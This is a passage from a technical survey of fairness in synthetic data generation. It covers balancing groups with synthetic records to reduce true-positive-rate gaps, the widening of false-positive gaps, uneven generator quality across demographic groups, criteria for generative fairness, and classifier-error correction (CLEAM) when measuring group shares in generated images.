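Two groups and two outcomes divide a dataset into four cells: A+, A−, B+ and B−. Ma and colleagues assume that group is not an input to the classifier, so a single rule applies to everyone and the largest cells influence that rule most. Suppose a lender has 1,100 past borrowers, "+" means that the person repaid, and the only feature is type of work.

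| Cell | Salaried | Freelance | No job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 320 | 40 | 40 | 400 |
| A− | 80 | 20 | 300 | 400 |
| B+ | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| B− | 40 | 80 | 80 | 200 |

The most accurate rule approves applicants whose type of work had more repayers than defaulters. It approves salaried people, of whom 370 repaid and 120 defaulted, and rejects freelancers, of whom 80 repaid and 100 defaulted. The lender therefore approves 80% of the repayers in group A but only 50% of those in group B, where freelancing is more common, which gives a TPR gap of 0.30.

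Adding 100 synthetic records that follow the B+ cell's real distribution doubles the cell and gives both groups a base rate of one half. Among freelancers, positive records now outnumber negative ones 120 to 100, so the new rule approves freelancers. This raises the TPR to 0.90 in both groups and closes the gap.

The general version is a short formula. Adding B+ records until the base rates match multiplies the odds of a positive outcome, for people with features x, by

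1 + (OR − 1) × ω(x)

OR is group A's overall odds of a positive outcome divided by group B's, and ω(x) is group B's share of the positive people with features x. For the freelancers, OR is 2 and ω is 0.5, so their odds of repaying rise from 0.8 to 1.2. The factor is never below 1, so extra B+ records can only enlarge the set of people whom the best classifier marks positive. The set grows most where group B's positives are concentrated.

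A difference in group size can cause a TPR gap even when the base rates are equal, because the classifier mostly follows the larger group's pattern. This hurts the smaller group, B, if its members near the boundary are more likely to be positive than members of group A with the same features, and helps it if they are less likely to be positive.

### The main theorem

Full balancing adds records to every cell until all four are as large as the largest. The main theorem compares the most accurate classifier for the original data with the most accurate one for the balanced data, and bounds the improvement from below:

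fall in TPR gap ≥ K × [ log(1 + (OR − 1)(b + κ)) + c′(α₁ − ½) + log((1 − π)/π) ] − C√ε

The three terms in the brackets come from equalizing base rates, group sizes and outcomes. Here b is group B's share of all positives, α₁ is group A's share of all negatives, and π is group A's base rate. The constant κ measures how far group B's share of the positives just below the boundary exceeds b, and c′ measures how strongly extra weight on group B raises the predicted odds there. K grows with κ and the number of positives near the boundary. The last term accounts for the generator's imperfections.

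Besides technical conditions on smoothness, the theorem requires that:

- group B has the lower base rate, and group A's is at most one half;
- A− is larger than B−;
- just below the boundary, group B makes up more of the positives than it does overall;
- in the same region, once base rates are equal, members of group B are more likely to be positive than members of group A with the same features;
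- after balancing, group A's TPR is still at least as high as group B's.

These conditions nearly amount to assuming the conclusion, because the gap has to shrink if group B's positives are concentrated in the region that balancing adds to the approved set and the change does not overshoot. The theorem's contribution is the size of the effect and its three sources. The conditions are also stricter than necessary. Full balancing still closes the lender's TPR gap even though freelancers in group B are worse risks than freelancers in group A after the base rates match, which violates the fourth condition.

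A gap can remain after full balancing, because the positives in group A and group B can still differ when cell sizes are equal. Ma and colleagues show that with more data and better generators, the trained classifier's gap converges to the ideal balanced classifier's gap, which may be well above zero.

### True records and generated ones

Every term in the bound except the last assumes that the extra records are drawn from each cell's true distribution. With unlimited data, adding such records has the same effect as giving the existing ones more weight. With limited data, a newly recruited person adds information about the group, but a generated record usually doesn't, because the generator learned from the same people who are already in the classifier's training data. A generated record may still help by filling sparse regions with plausible combinations of features, or by adding information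 from outside data if the generator was pretrained.

The error ε is an average of the generator's error in each cell, weighted by the share of the balanced dataset made up of synthetic records from that cell. A scarce cell therefore counts most, and the generator also has the least data to learn from there. Suppose the lender's generator gives its 100 new B+ records the work pattern of A+, in which only 10% freelance. Freelancers then still fail, by 90 to 100, and the TPR gap stays at 0.30 even though the base rates now match.

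### Choosing how many records to add

Making the cells equal in size may not give the best mix, so Ma and colleagues propose a search procedure called Accuracy-Constrained Adaptive Synthetic Augmentation (ACASA), which they use in simulations.

1. Split the real training records into three parts. In turn, hold out one part and fit the generators on the other two.
2. Start with no synthetic records. Consider adding to one cell, or removing earlier additions from it, in steps of 20% of the largest cell's size.
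3. For each option, train the classifier on the augmented data and measure its TPR gap and error on the held-out real records.
4. Discard options that raise the error by more than 0.01 above that of the classifier with no synthetic data. Take the remaining option with the smallest TPR gap, provided that it improves the gap by more than 0.003, and repeat.
5. If no single change qualifies, try nearby combinations that change several cells at once. If these fail too, stop, refit the generators on all the training records and train the final classifier.

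Step 3 tests on real people, so it needs the group and true outcome of everyone in the held-out data. Ma and colleagues also prove that the chosen mix is close to the best one that meets the accuracy limit, but the proof assumes that only one mix is best. They acknowledge that a perfect generator would violate this assumption, because enlarging all four cells in proportion would change nothing.

### Results

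The main simulation has 15 features and training cells of 2,000 (A+), 3,000 (A−), 1,000 (B+) and 3,000 (B−). Most of the synthetic records come from SMOTE, an old method that places new records on the line between a real record and one of its neighbours, or from its variant ADASYN. Other versions in the comparison only reweight the real records. All versions use logistic regression, and the figures are averages over 200 runs.

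| Training data | TPR gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real records only | 0.280 | 0.619 |
| Full balancing, weights only | 0.236 | 0.735 |
| Full balancing, SMOTE | 0.214 | 0.756 |
| Full balancing, ADASYN | 0.206 | 0.758 |
| ACASA, weights only | 0.167 | 0.731 |
| ACASA, SMOTE | 0.145 | 0.753 |
| ACASA, ADASYN | 0.153 | 0.752 |

Choosing the mix matters more than generating the records. With weights alone, ACASA achieves 84% of the reduction in the TPR gap that it achieves with SMOTE, and it beats full balancing with either generator. Synthetic records do reduce the gap further, since the 95% intervals for ACASA with SMOTE and with weights don't overlap. The theorem doesn't explain this further reduction. SMOTE's records lie on a limited set of line segments, and Ma and colleagues don't claim that SMOTE meets their condition on generator error.

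The jump in accuracy was measured on a test set with 5,000 people in each cell, which favors a classifier that treats the cells as equally important. On a population with the original proportions, the classifier trained on unbalanced data could well be more accurate, as the researchers point out.

Further simulations made group B progressively smaller. Augmentation gave erratic results when the smallest cell had only a few dozen real records left.

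Another test of ACASA used the COMPAS data, with sex as the sensitive attribute and 100 random splits. Full balancing narrowed the TPR gap between men and women, and ACASA narrowed it further, mostly because of its first change. A diffusion model and SMOTE did about equally well when the limit was on accuracy. The paper reports these results only as charts, none of which show the FPR gap.

### When the FPR gap widens

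The lender example shows what can go wrong. Freelancers make up 40% of the defaulters in group B and 5% of those in group A, so approving freelancers lets through a much larger share of group B's defaulters.

| | TPR, A | TPR, B | TPR gap | FPR, A | FPR, B | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records only | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| With 100 extra B+ records | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

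Equal opportunity now holds exactly, but the violation of equalized odds is larger than before, whether measured by the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps or by their sum. ACASA would still accept this change under the settings used for COMPAS, because accuracy falls from 77.3% to 75.5%, which is within the 2.5-point limit. It would reject the change if step 4 used the larger of the two gaps instead of the TPR gap, but none of the proofs cover that version.

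The same thing happens with real data. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2024) compared five generators and four ways of allocating the new records, testing on real people's records. On the Adult income data, balancing all four cells of sex and income with CART, which generates one column at a time using decision trees, reduced the TPR gap from 0.059 to 0.048 but raised the sum of the TPR and FPR gaps from 0.122 to 0.138. The FPR gap must therefore have grown from 0.063 to 0.090. None of the five generators reduced the sum when used to balance all four cells.

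A more modest allocation, the one used in the lender example, did better. It adds records only to the smaller group, until that group's base rate matches the larger group's. On Adult, this reduced the sum of the gaps between men and women with four of the five generators, to 0.079 in the best case, and the sum by race with all five. Panagiotou and colleagues suggest it works because it needs fewer synthetic records. On their other three datasets, the differences between men and women were small and varied in direction, so the advantage may be specific to Adult.

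### When the generator models the small group badly

Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, measured how much worse generators do on small groups. They ask whether every group loses the same amount of quality when synthetic data replaces real data. This differs from equalized odds because a generator that perfectly reproduced real-world unfairness would pass their test.

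A generator may fail to reproduce a group's data faithfully for several reasons. It may be too simple to represent the relations between columns in one group, yet able to represent the simpler relations in another. A small group also provides fewer records from which to estimate those relations, and noise added for privacy distorts small counts proportionally more. In tests on artificial data where one group made up 10% of the records, every generator without strong privacy protection reproduced that group less faithfully.

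The test on real data used census records of about 490,000 Americans, with roughly ten white people for every black person. The table shows results for AIM, a leading generator, run without privacy noise. Fidelity error is the average distance between the real and synthetic distributions of pairs of columns, multiplied by 100. AUC loss is the drop in a classifier's AUC on real people, in hundredths, when it is trained on synthetic data.

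| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity error, one generator for all | 3.17 | 3.48 | 12.03 | 11.21 |
| Fidelity error, one generator per group | 1.55 | 1.72 | 2.98 | 3.16 |
| AUC loss, one generator for all | 0.74 | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.48 |
| AUC loss, one generator per group | 0.68 | 1.18 | 1.41 | 0.82 |

A shortage of records explains little of the shared generator's error for black people. The separate generators were trained on data from the same black people, some tens of thousands of them, yet their error was about three quarters lower. The error more likely arises because a shared generator learns the relations that fit the majority. Fitting a generator to a small group alone is therefore worth considering when augmenting that group.

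But better fidelity does not guarantee a better classifier. Fitting PrivBayes, another generator, separately to each group under loose privacy protection halved the fidelity error for black men, from 14.31 to 6.90, but raised their AUC loss from 2.18 to 3.41. Andrey and colleagues suspect that the separate generators miss some relations that help predict income and are easier to learn from everyone's data. AUC loss also doesn't translate directly into a TPR or FPR gap, so anyone who cares about those gaps has to measure them.

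### Private generators

Many organizations generate synthetic data to protect privacy. The strongest common guarantee is differential privacy, which requires enough randomness in the generator's training that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. This ε is a privacy setting, unrelated to the generator error above. A smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection.

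Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, found that the noise added for privacy can distort group sizes in opposite directions. As privacy became stricter, PrivBayes made groups more equal in size, while PATE-GAN, which trains a GAN on noisy votes from several discriminators, made the small group even smaller. When women were under 10% of the Adult records, PATE-GAN generated almost no women under most privacy settings. But with both methods, a classifier trained on the synthetic data lost more accuracy on the small group. Equal group sizes in a private dataset are therefore poor evidence that the small group is well modelled. Ganev and colleagues compared overall accuracy within each group, which can hide opposite changes in the false positive and false negative rates.

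Privacy protection also weakens the case for separate generators. In the census experiment, strict protection (ε = 1) raised the separate AIM generators' fidelity error from 2.98 to 8.12 for black men, but only from 1.55 to 2.57 for white men.

For those who receive such data, correcting the classifier's decisions may be the safer option. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) tested fairness corrections before, during and after classifier training, on four datasets with private generators. Corrections after training, including post-processing for equalized odds, balanced fairness and accuracy most consistently. Reweighing, which like augmentation changes how much each cell counts, also reduced gaps reliably but often reduced accuracy more. A correction that uses only the synthetic records does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

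### Training repeatedly on synthetic data

Published synthetic records can end up in the training data of later generators, which then learn the earlier generators' mistakes. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) simulated this with images in *Fairness Feedback Loops*. In the simplest version, one generator supplies all the images, and each new classifier learns from labels that the previous classifier assigned. On house-number photographs artificially coloured to create two groups, the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps grew by about 0.2 over 40 rounds.

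The damage came faster when each generator also learned from the previous one's images. On CelebA, again with attractiveness as the outcome, the generated faces were of little use for training after at most five rounds. The share of faces from the gender group that the simulation treats as disadvantaged eventually fell to zero, which left a classifier trained on them no examples from which to learn about that group.

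An auditor could easily miss this decline because it showed up only on original data. When Wyllie and colleagues scored each classifier in the simplest version against its predecessor's labels, accuracy was close to 100% and the equalized odds gap was close to zero.

Mixing in an equal amount of real data slowed the decline considerably. Selecting training batches with equal numbers from each cell often helped too. But for the house numbers, balancing the generators' batches preserved the smaller group's share but made the classifiers' error rates less equal. For a set of faces with seven racial categories, balancing could not repair the gaps because the generator produced too few usable examples of the smallest groups to select from.

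Language models show a similar pattern. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small model on biographies it had written, then had it choose between two occupations for real people. When each synthetic biography began with a few real words, their gap score, which combines the squared TPR gaps between men and women across 28 occupations, rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. They conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. The first round supports this, since the gap score rose to 15.8 while accuracy held steady, but the largest jump came in the fourth round, by which time the model's general knowledge test score had already fallen from 42 to 34.

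When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples, the gap score rose to 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then accuracy had dropped from 80% to 72%, so the smaller gap does not mean the model had recovered.

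## Equal group shares and equal quality in generated images and text

The tests so far judge a generator by a classifier trained on its output. Researchers who judge the samples directly usually count how many show each group. Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, argue that counting is not enough, because a generator can produce every group in the right numbers and still portray one badly.

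### Two criteria about shares

The counting criteria had no standard names, so Vérine and colleagues supplied two:

- Equalized generative odds: every group makes up the same share of the generated samples.
- Matching generative odds: each group's share of the generated samples equals its share of the target data, the real data that the generator should imitate.

For example, FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, is 44% male and 56% female. Matching generative odds requires the same split in the generated faces, whereas equalized generative odds requires 50% of each. A generator can satisfy both criteria only if the groups are the same size in the target data.

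Despite their names, both criteria are closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, because neither compares people with the same true outcome. If we think of generation as selecting people from the target population, a group's selection rate is proportional to its generated share divided by its target share. Matching generative odds makes this ratio equal for all groups, just as demographic parity makes acceptance rates equal. Equalized generative odds gives the smaller groups a higher ratio, which on FFHQ would be 1.14 for men and 0.89 for women.

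### How equal shares can hide unequal quality

To compare quality, Vérine and colleagues use f-divergences, a family of measures of how far a generator's distribution Q is from the target distribution P. For each possible sample x, take the ratio of its probability under P to its probability under Q. A convex function f, with f(1) = 0, turns this ratio into a score, and the divergence is the average score over the generator's samples:

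D(P‖Q) = Σ q(x) × f(p(x)/q(x))

An extra term covers real samples that the generator never produces. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical. Different choices of f give different measures, including the Jensen-Shannon divergence in FairGAN's objective and the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

If the group shares match the target, the overall divergence is the average of the groups' own divergences, weighted by their shares, so it can hide large differences between groups. In the paper's example, the target consists of two bell curves of equal size, one on each side of zero, and each side is a group. The generator is a single bell curve, rescaled so that half of its samples fall on each side. Several such curves satisfy the two share criteria perfectly and have an overall Jensen-Shannon divergence of 1. One of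 them fits both groups about equally well. Another sits towards one side, with a divergence of 0.02 for the group there and 1.98 for the other.

Theorem 3.1 generalizes this. Suppose that all groups have equal shares in the target data. Then for any overall divergence ε above zero and any γ smaller than ε, some generator has the right shares and an overall divergence of exactly ε, yet its divergence for one group is at least γ larger than for every other. With two groups, the proof gives one a divergence of ε + γ/2 and the other ε − γ/2, which average to ε. (This fails if ε + γ/2 is above the largest value the divergence can take, an exception that the theorem omits.)

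Vérine and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that a generator can do "arbitrarily worse" on one group. The gap that the theorem guarantees is smaller than the overall divergence, so it is small for a good generator. By the averaging rule, no group's divergence can exceed the overall divergence divided by the group's share of the data. That limit is twice the overall divergence for each of two equal groups, and a hundred times the overall divergence for a group that makes up 1% of the data. The risk is therefore greatest for small groups, which the theorem does not cover.

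### Equalized generative treatment

Their alternative, equalized generative treatment, requires the divergence between real and generated data to be the same for every group, or to differ between groups by at most a tolerance δ. It does not limit the size of the divergence, so a generator that portrays every group equally badly satisfies it.

Under this criterion, the group that is hardest to model limits overall quality. Suppose the lowest divergence a generator can achieve is 0.10 for the larger group, which makes up 90% of the data, and 0.30 for the smaller one. Fitting each group as well as possible gives an overall divergence of 0.12. Requiring exactly equal quality raises it to at least 0.30, because the generator must fit the larger group as badly as the smaller one, and the smaller group does not benefit. In general, if the shares match, the overall divergence is at least the lowest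 achievable divergence for the hardest group minus δ.

In the lecture slides *Fairness in Generative Modelling*, Vérine (2025) notes that some divergences mainly penalize missing variety and others mainly penalize unrealistic samples. A generator could treat groups equally by one divergence and unequally by another, so Vérine suggests checking several.

### Min-max fine-tuning

A penalty on the differences between groups would be the most direct way to train for this criterion. Vérine and colleagues consider it impractical, because it might have to raise one group's divergence while lowering another's, and the usual training methods can push a divergence in only one direction. They instead minimize the largest group divergence, starting from an existing model:

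1. Take a batch of real examples with known groups, and calculate the model's average training loss for each group.
2. Update a running average of each group's loss, so that one unusual batch does not decide the next step.
3. Find the group with the highest running average, and update the model using that group's loss alone.

With a diffusion model, different groups may do worst at different noise levels, so the method picks the worst group separately at each level.

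Min-max training need not produce equal treatment. In the example above, it would leave the divergences at 0.10 and 0.30, since making results worse for the larger group would not help the smaller one. This seems to me an advantage.

### Results on faces and biographies

The experiments use precision and recall instead of a single divergence. Precision is the share of generated samples that fall within the range of the real data, so it is low when the samples are unrealistic. Recall is the share of real data that falls within the range of the generated samples, so it is low when the samples have too little variety.

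Overall precision and recall can hide large differences in quality between groups. Vérine and colleagues made two sets of generated faces with the correct shares of men and women. In the first, they added mild noise and some duplicates to both groups. In the second, they added strong noise and duplicates to the men only. Overall precision was 79% in the first set and 77% in the second, and overall recall was 60% in both. But in the second set, recall was 91% for women and under 2% for men.

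The main experiments looked for such gaps in existing models. The face experiments used two versions of EDM, a diffusion model trained on FFHQ, called VP and VE after the way they handle noise. In the text experiments, small Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 language models wrote short Wikipedia-style biographies. About 75% of the real biographies in the dataset are of men. An image classifier sorted the generated faces into male and female, so its mistakes could affect both the shares and the quality measures. For biographies, a program counted pronouns such as "he" and "she" and assigned the gender whose pronouns appeared more often.

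The table shows precision and recall in percent for two of the models, before and after min-max training. The face figures are for samples with matching shares.

| Model | Precision, men | Precision, women | Recall, men | Recall, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, VP, original | 95.2 | 97.2 | 91.7 | 87.5 |
| Faces, VP, min-max | 96.8 | 96.7 | 86.6 | 86.4 |
| Biographies, Llama 3B, original | 53.1 | 78.4 | 87.4 | 72.3 |
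| Biographies, Llama 3B, min-max | 54.8 | 77.1 | 85.8 | 72.9 |

The original Llama model's biographies of women were more realistic but less varied than its biographies of men. The gaps were much smaller for generated faces. Women's faces were also less varied, as measured by recall, even though women are the larger group in FFHQ, so a shortage of examples cannot fully explain the difference.

Min-max training almost closed the gaps for VP, but mostly by lowering scores. Recall fell for both groups and precision fell for women, while precision improved for men. One likely reason is that the method chooses the worst group by training loss, which is a rough guide to the quality of finished samples. Training a version of VP that takes gender as an input also brought the groups' losses closer together, but it widened the recall gap from 4.2 to 6.8 points.

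Vérine and colleagues compared min-max training with that conditional approach and with reweighting, an older method that gives under-represented groups more weight in the loss. They combined the precision and recall gaps into one number. For faces, gaps in opposite directions cancel, as in the signed average odds difference, but for text they added the absolute gaps. The next table uses the sum of absolute gaps for both, in percentage points.

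| Model and shares | Original | Conditional | Reweighted | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, VP, matching | 6.2 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Faces, VP, equal | 6.7 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Faces, VE, matching | 6.5 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Faces, VE, equal | 2.6 | 12.9 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Biographies, Llama 1B | 32.6 | 26.9 | 30.5 | 27.3 |
| Biographies, Llama 3B | 40.4 | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.1 |
| Biographies, Gemma, pretrained | 33.0 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 30.8 |
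| Biographies, Gemma, instruction-tuned | 28.8 | 32.6 | 27.1 | 27.9 |

By this measure, reweighting is more consistent than min-max training, reducing the sum in all eight rows rather than seven, although the paper concludes that only min-max training reduces the gaps systematically. Min-max training often achieves the larger reduction, especially for faces with matching shares. The row where it fails to reduce the sum is VE with equal shares. Both gaps widened there, but the published combined gap fell from 1.8 to 0.3 because they cancelled. The improvements for text are modest under either formula, and the Llama 1B gap would grow from 9.7 to 11.8 under the formula used for faces.

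Small differences in these tables are not very reliable, because the estimates evidently vary with the set of samples and the tables include no standard deviations. For example, the original Llama 3B model has an estimated overall precision of 51.8%, which is below the figures for both men and women, even though a model's overall precision must by definition lie between the figures for its two groups.

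A generator can also narrow gaps without making any group worse. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) compares three generators of chest X-rays and eye images using FID, a distance between the features of real and generated images. CompDiff had the lowest FID in 28 of 29 comparisons, which covered the whole population and groups by sex, race and age. It also had the best score on a version of FID that accounts for variation between groups. But for combinations of sex, race and age with few images, the results were too uncertain to rank the generators.

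### What takes the place of the true outcome

Equalized generative treatment uses each group's real data as the standard for judging its generated data, much as a classifier is judged against the true outcome. Without that standard, a difference between groups is hard to interpret. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) treats variety as a sign of quality and measures how similar the generated faces within each group are to one another. But the measuring software may also give higher similarity scores to real faces in one group than in another, so a difference in similarity may not be caused by the generator.

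A generator's precision and recall correspond only partly to a classifier's error rates. Recall resembles a true positive rate, because both measure the share of real cases that the model captures. Precision resembles the share of a classifier's positive decisions that are right, which belongs with calibration. Nothing corresponds to the false positive rate, since there is no natural collection of faces that a generator should leave out. Equal precision and recall are therefore not a version of equalized odds. In the 2025 slides, Vérine left open whether the generative criteria fall into the same families as those for classifiers.

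There is no correct answer to check a generated face against, so researchers can only compare the generator's overall output with the real data, including any bias in that data. If the real biographies of women dwell on their marriages, a generator that reproduces this pattern perfectly has zero divergence for both groups. The similar criterion that Andrey and colleagues use for tabular data has the same limitation.

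Some generators have a correct answer for each sample. Image upsampling turns a blurred photograph of a real person into a sharp one, and the person in the result may appear to belong to a different group. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, define representation demographic parity, which requires that reconstructions be equally likely to stay in the person's own group, whatever that group is. Despite its name, this definition constrains error rates. They tested an upsampling method called PULSE with a generator trained on 80% dogs and 20% cats. It turned 80% of the cats into dogs but only 2% of the dogs into cats.

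Equal error rates can conflict with matching shares. Suppose that 10% of each species come out as the other. Of 80 dogs and 20 cats, 8 dogs become cats and 2 cats become dogs, leaving 74 dogs. Jalal and colleagues prove that the two criteria cannot both hold when one group is a majority and the blurred images do not perfectly distinguish it from the others. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2024) tested several upsampling methods on human faces and found none that was statistically fair by its measures. The method with the largest fairness violation after training on racially unbalanced data had the smallest after training on balanced data.

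### What equal treatment implies for a classifier

Equalized generative treatment does not guarantee equalized odds for a classifier trained on the samples. Even a perfect generator, with zero divergence for every group, passes on whatever gap the real data would have produced. An imperfect one can create a gap that was not there before. Suppose that a lender's real records are the same for men and women, but the generator distorts them differently:

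| Per 100 people | Real, either sex | Generated men | Generated women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job, repaid | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Steady job, defaulted | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| No steady job, repaid | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| No steady job, defaulted | 40 | 50 | 40 |

The generated records have a total variation distance of 0.20 from the real data for both sexes, so the generator treats them exactly equally. The most accurate classifier trained on the real records approves everyone with a steady job and satisfies equalized odds. The most accurate one trained on the generated records, with sex as an input, approves men with steady jobs and no women. On real people, it has a TPR gap of 0.80 and an FPR gap of 0.20.

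Small distances between each group's real and generated data protect equalized odds better than distances that are merely equal across groups. For any classifier, a group's TPR on generated data differs from its TPR on real data by at most the total variation distance between the group's real and generated positive cases. The same holds for the FPR and the negative cases. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) derive related limits on how far violations of equalized odds can grow when the data change in particular ways, in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*.

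A small distance between a group's real and generated data can hide a larger distance among its positive cases, just as an overall figure can hide a badly modelled group. If 10% of a group's members are positive in both the real and the generated data, a distance of 0.02 for the group allows a distance of up to 0.20 among the positive members. To protect against gaps in equalized odds, a criterion would therefore have to limit the distance separately for each combination of group and outcome.

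## Estimating group shares in generated images with an imperfect classifier

To check either group shares or quality, researchers need to know which group each generated image shows. A generated face belongs to no real person, so they have no one to ask and no record to check. Its group is the one people perceive in the picture, or an estimate of that perception from an attribute classifier, a model that predicts the sensitive attribute from the image. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the faces produced by eight image generators as "male-coded" or "female-coded".

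When Wei and colleagues asked 19 people to judge race from faces, the raters identified white, black and Asian faces with 89% to 97% accuracy but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. The researchers combined those three groups into one category because they think the difficulty lies in judging race by appearance, not in their classifier.

People agree more about gender, so many audits have a classifier label thousands of images and report the shares uncorrected. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, showed that these shares can be misleading even when the classifier is accurate. They proposed CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement) to correct the shares measured for a generator. Two of them had studied the problem in *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2021), using sets of images with a known mix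 of groups in place of a real generator.

### The correction formula

Let p₀ be the true share of images that show group 0. The classifier labels a share α₀ of group 0 correctly and a share α₁ of group 1 correctly. An image can receive the label "group 0" because it shows group 0 and the classifier is right, or because it shows group 1 and the classifier is wrong. The measured share is therefore

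p̂₀ = p₀ × α₀ + (1 − p₀) × (1 − α₁)

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 generated faces show women (group 0), and that α₀ is 0.95 and α₁ is 0.99. The classifier finds 570 of the women and mislabels 4 of the 400 men as women, so the measured share is 0.574 instead of 0.60. Solving the equation for p₀ recovers the true share:

p₀ = (p̂₀ − (1 − α₁)) / (α₀ + α₁ − 1) = (0.574 − 0.01) / 0.94 = 0.60

The size of the error depends on the mix of images as well as on the classifier. If one sixth of the faces showed women, the number of women labeled as men would equal the number of men labeled as women, and the measured share would be correct. If half the faces showed women, the measured share would be 0.48, so a balanced generator would look slightly biased against women.

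Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues point out that the labeled images used to measure α₀ and α₁ do not need to have the same mix of groups as the images under study, as long as α₀ and α₁ are the same for both sets. An auditor can therefore measure the accuracies on equal numbers of men and women and apply them to a generator that produces mostly men.

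The smaller the denominator, the more the correction magnifies errors in the measured share. A denominator of 0.94 increases an error by 6%, while a denominator of 0.20 makes it five times as large. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the two accuracies add up to little more than 1, the sum expected from guessing.

For three or more groups, the single equation becomes a set of linear equations, with a separate rate for each combination of true and predicted group.

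Recalibrating the classifier's confidence does not correct the estimated shares. Temperature scaling, a common method, makes the classifier's probabilities more realistic but doesn't change which labels it chooses, so the counts stay the same. When Teo and colleagues tried it on the attribute "attractive", the average error stayed at 12.4%, compared with 2.0% for CLEAM.

### The interval estimate

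CLEAM also gives a range for the true share:

1. Generate 30 batches of 400 images and calculate the measured share in each.
2. Take the mean of the 30 shares, and add and subtract 1.96 times their standard deviation divided by √30. This is an ordinary 95% interval for the measured share.
3. Put both ends of the interval through the correction formula.

For one generator in the study, the measured interval for women's share was 0.602 to 0.618, and the corrected interval was 0.629 to 0.646. The corrected interval is slightly wider because the correction divides by a number below 1.

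This interval accounts for chance variation in the generated images but treats α₀ and α₁ as exact, although they are estimated from a limited number of labeled images. Lee, Zeng and colleagues use an interval that includes this uncertainty, which can make it much wider. In the example above, the variation in 12,000 generated images alone gives a margin of about ±0.009. If the accuracies are estimated from 200 labeled images of each gender, the full margin is about ±0.022.

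### Testing CLEAM on hand-labeled images

To test the correction, Teo and colleagues needed a set of generated images in which they knew each group's true share. They took about 9,000 faces each from StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, two GANs trained on photographs of celebrities, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Four paid workers labeled each image. Teo and colleagues used the majority label and discarded images labeled "unidentifiable", which were about 3% of the GAN images and 1% of the Stable Diffusion ones. All four workers agreed on 97% of the GAN images and 99% of the Stable Diffusion ones.

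They then drew 30 batches of 400 images from each set and had classifiers label them. For the GANs, they trained four kinds of classifier and measured their accuracy on real photographs. For Stable Diffusion, they used CLIP, a general model that matches images to descriptions. The table shows some of the results for gender.

| Generator or prompt | Classifier | Accuracy, women / men | True share of women | Measured | Corrected |
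|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | ResNet-18 | 0.947 / 0.983 | 0.642 | 0.610 | 0.638 |
| StyleGAN2 | VGG-16 | 0.801 / 0.919 | 0.642 | 0.532 | 0.636 |
| StyleSwin | ResNet-18 | 0.947 / 0.983 | 0.656 | 0.620 | 0.648 |
| StyleSwin | VGG-16 | 0.801 / 0.919 | 0.656 | 0.555 | 0.668 |
| Stable Diffusion, "an individual" | CLIP | 0.998 / 0.975 | 0.186 | 0.203 | 0.187 |
| Stable Diffusion, "one person" | CLIP | 0.998 / 0.975 | 0.226 | 0.241 | 0.230 |
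| Stable Diffusion, "a person" | CLIP | 0.998 / 0.975 | 0.548 | 0.556 | 0.548 |

Teo and colleagues report errors as a percentage of the true share. In the first row, ResNet-18 is right about 97% of the time, yet the measured share is 3.2 percentage points too low, an error of 4.98%. The correction reduces this to 0.62%. The largest uncorrected error for the GANs is 17.13%, in the second row. The same gap in percentage points produces a larger relative error when the group is small. For "an individual", the measured share is off by 1.7 points, which is 9.14% of women's true share but would be only about 2% of men's.

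The corrected shares are all close to the true shares, but the intervals are too narrow. Across the two GANs, four classifiers and two attributes (gender and black hair), the published interval contains the true share in 11 of 16 cases, when about 15 would be expected. This is probably because the intervals don't account for errors in the assumed accuracies. None of the 16 uncorrected intervals contains the true share.

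The correction matters most for attributes that are hard to judge. In a simulation with real photographs, Teo and colleagues used a classifier for "young" with accuracies of 0.749 and 0.852 for the two groups. The classifier measured a true share of 0.90 as 0.69, and CLEAM corrected this to 0.905.

The Stable Diffusion results also depend heavily on wording. Changing "one person" to "a person" raised women's share from 23% to 55%, a far larger difference than any classifier error in the table.

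### What this means for earlier results

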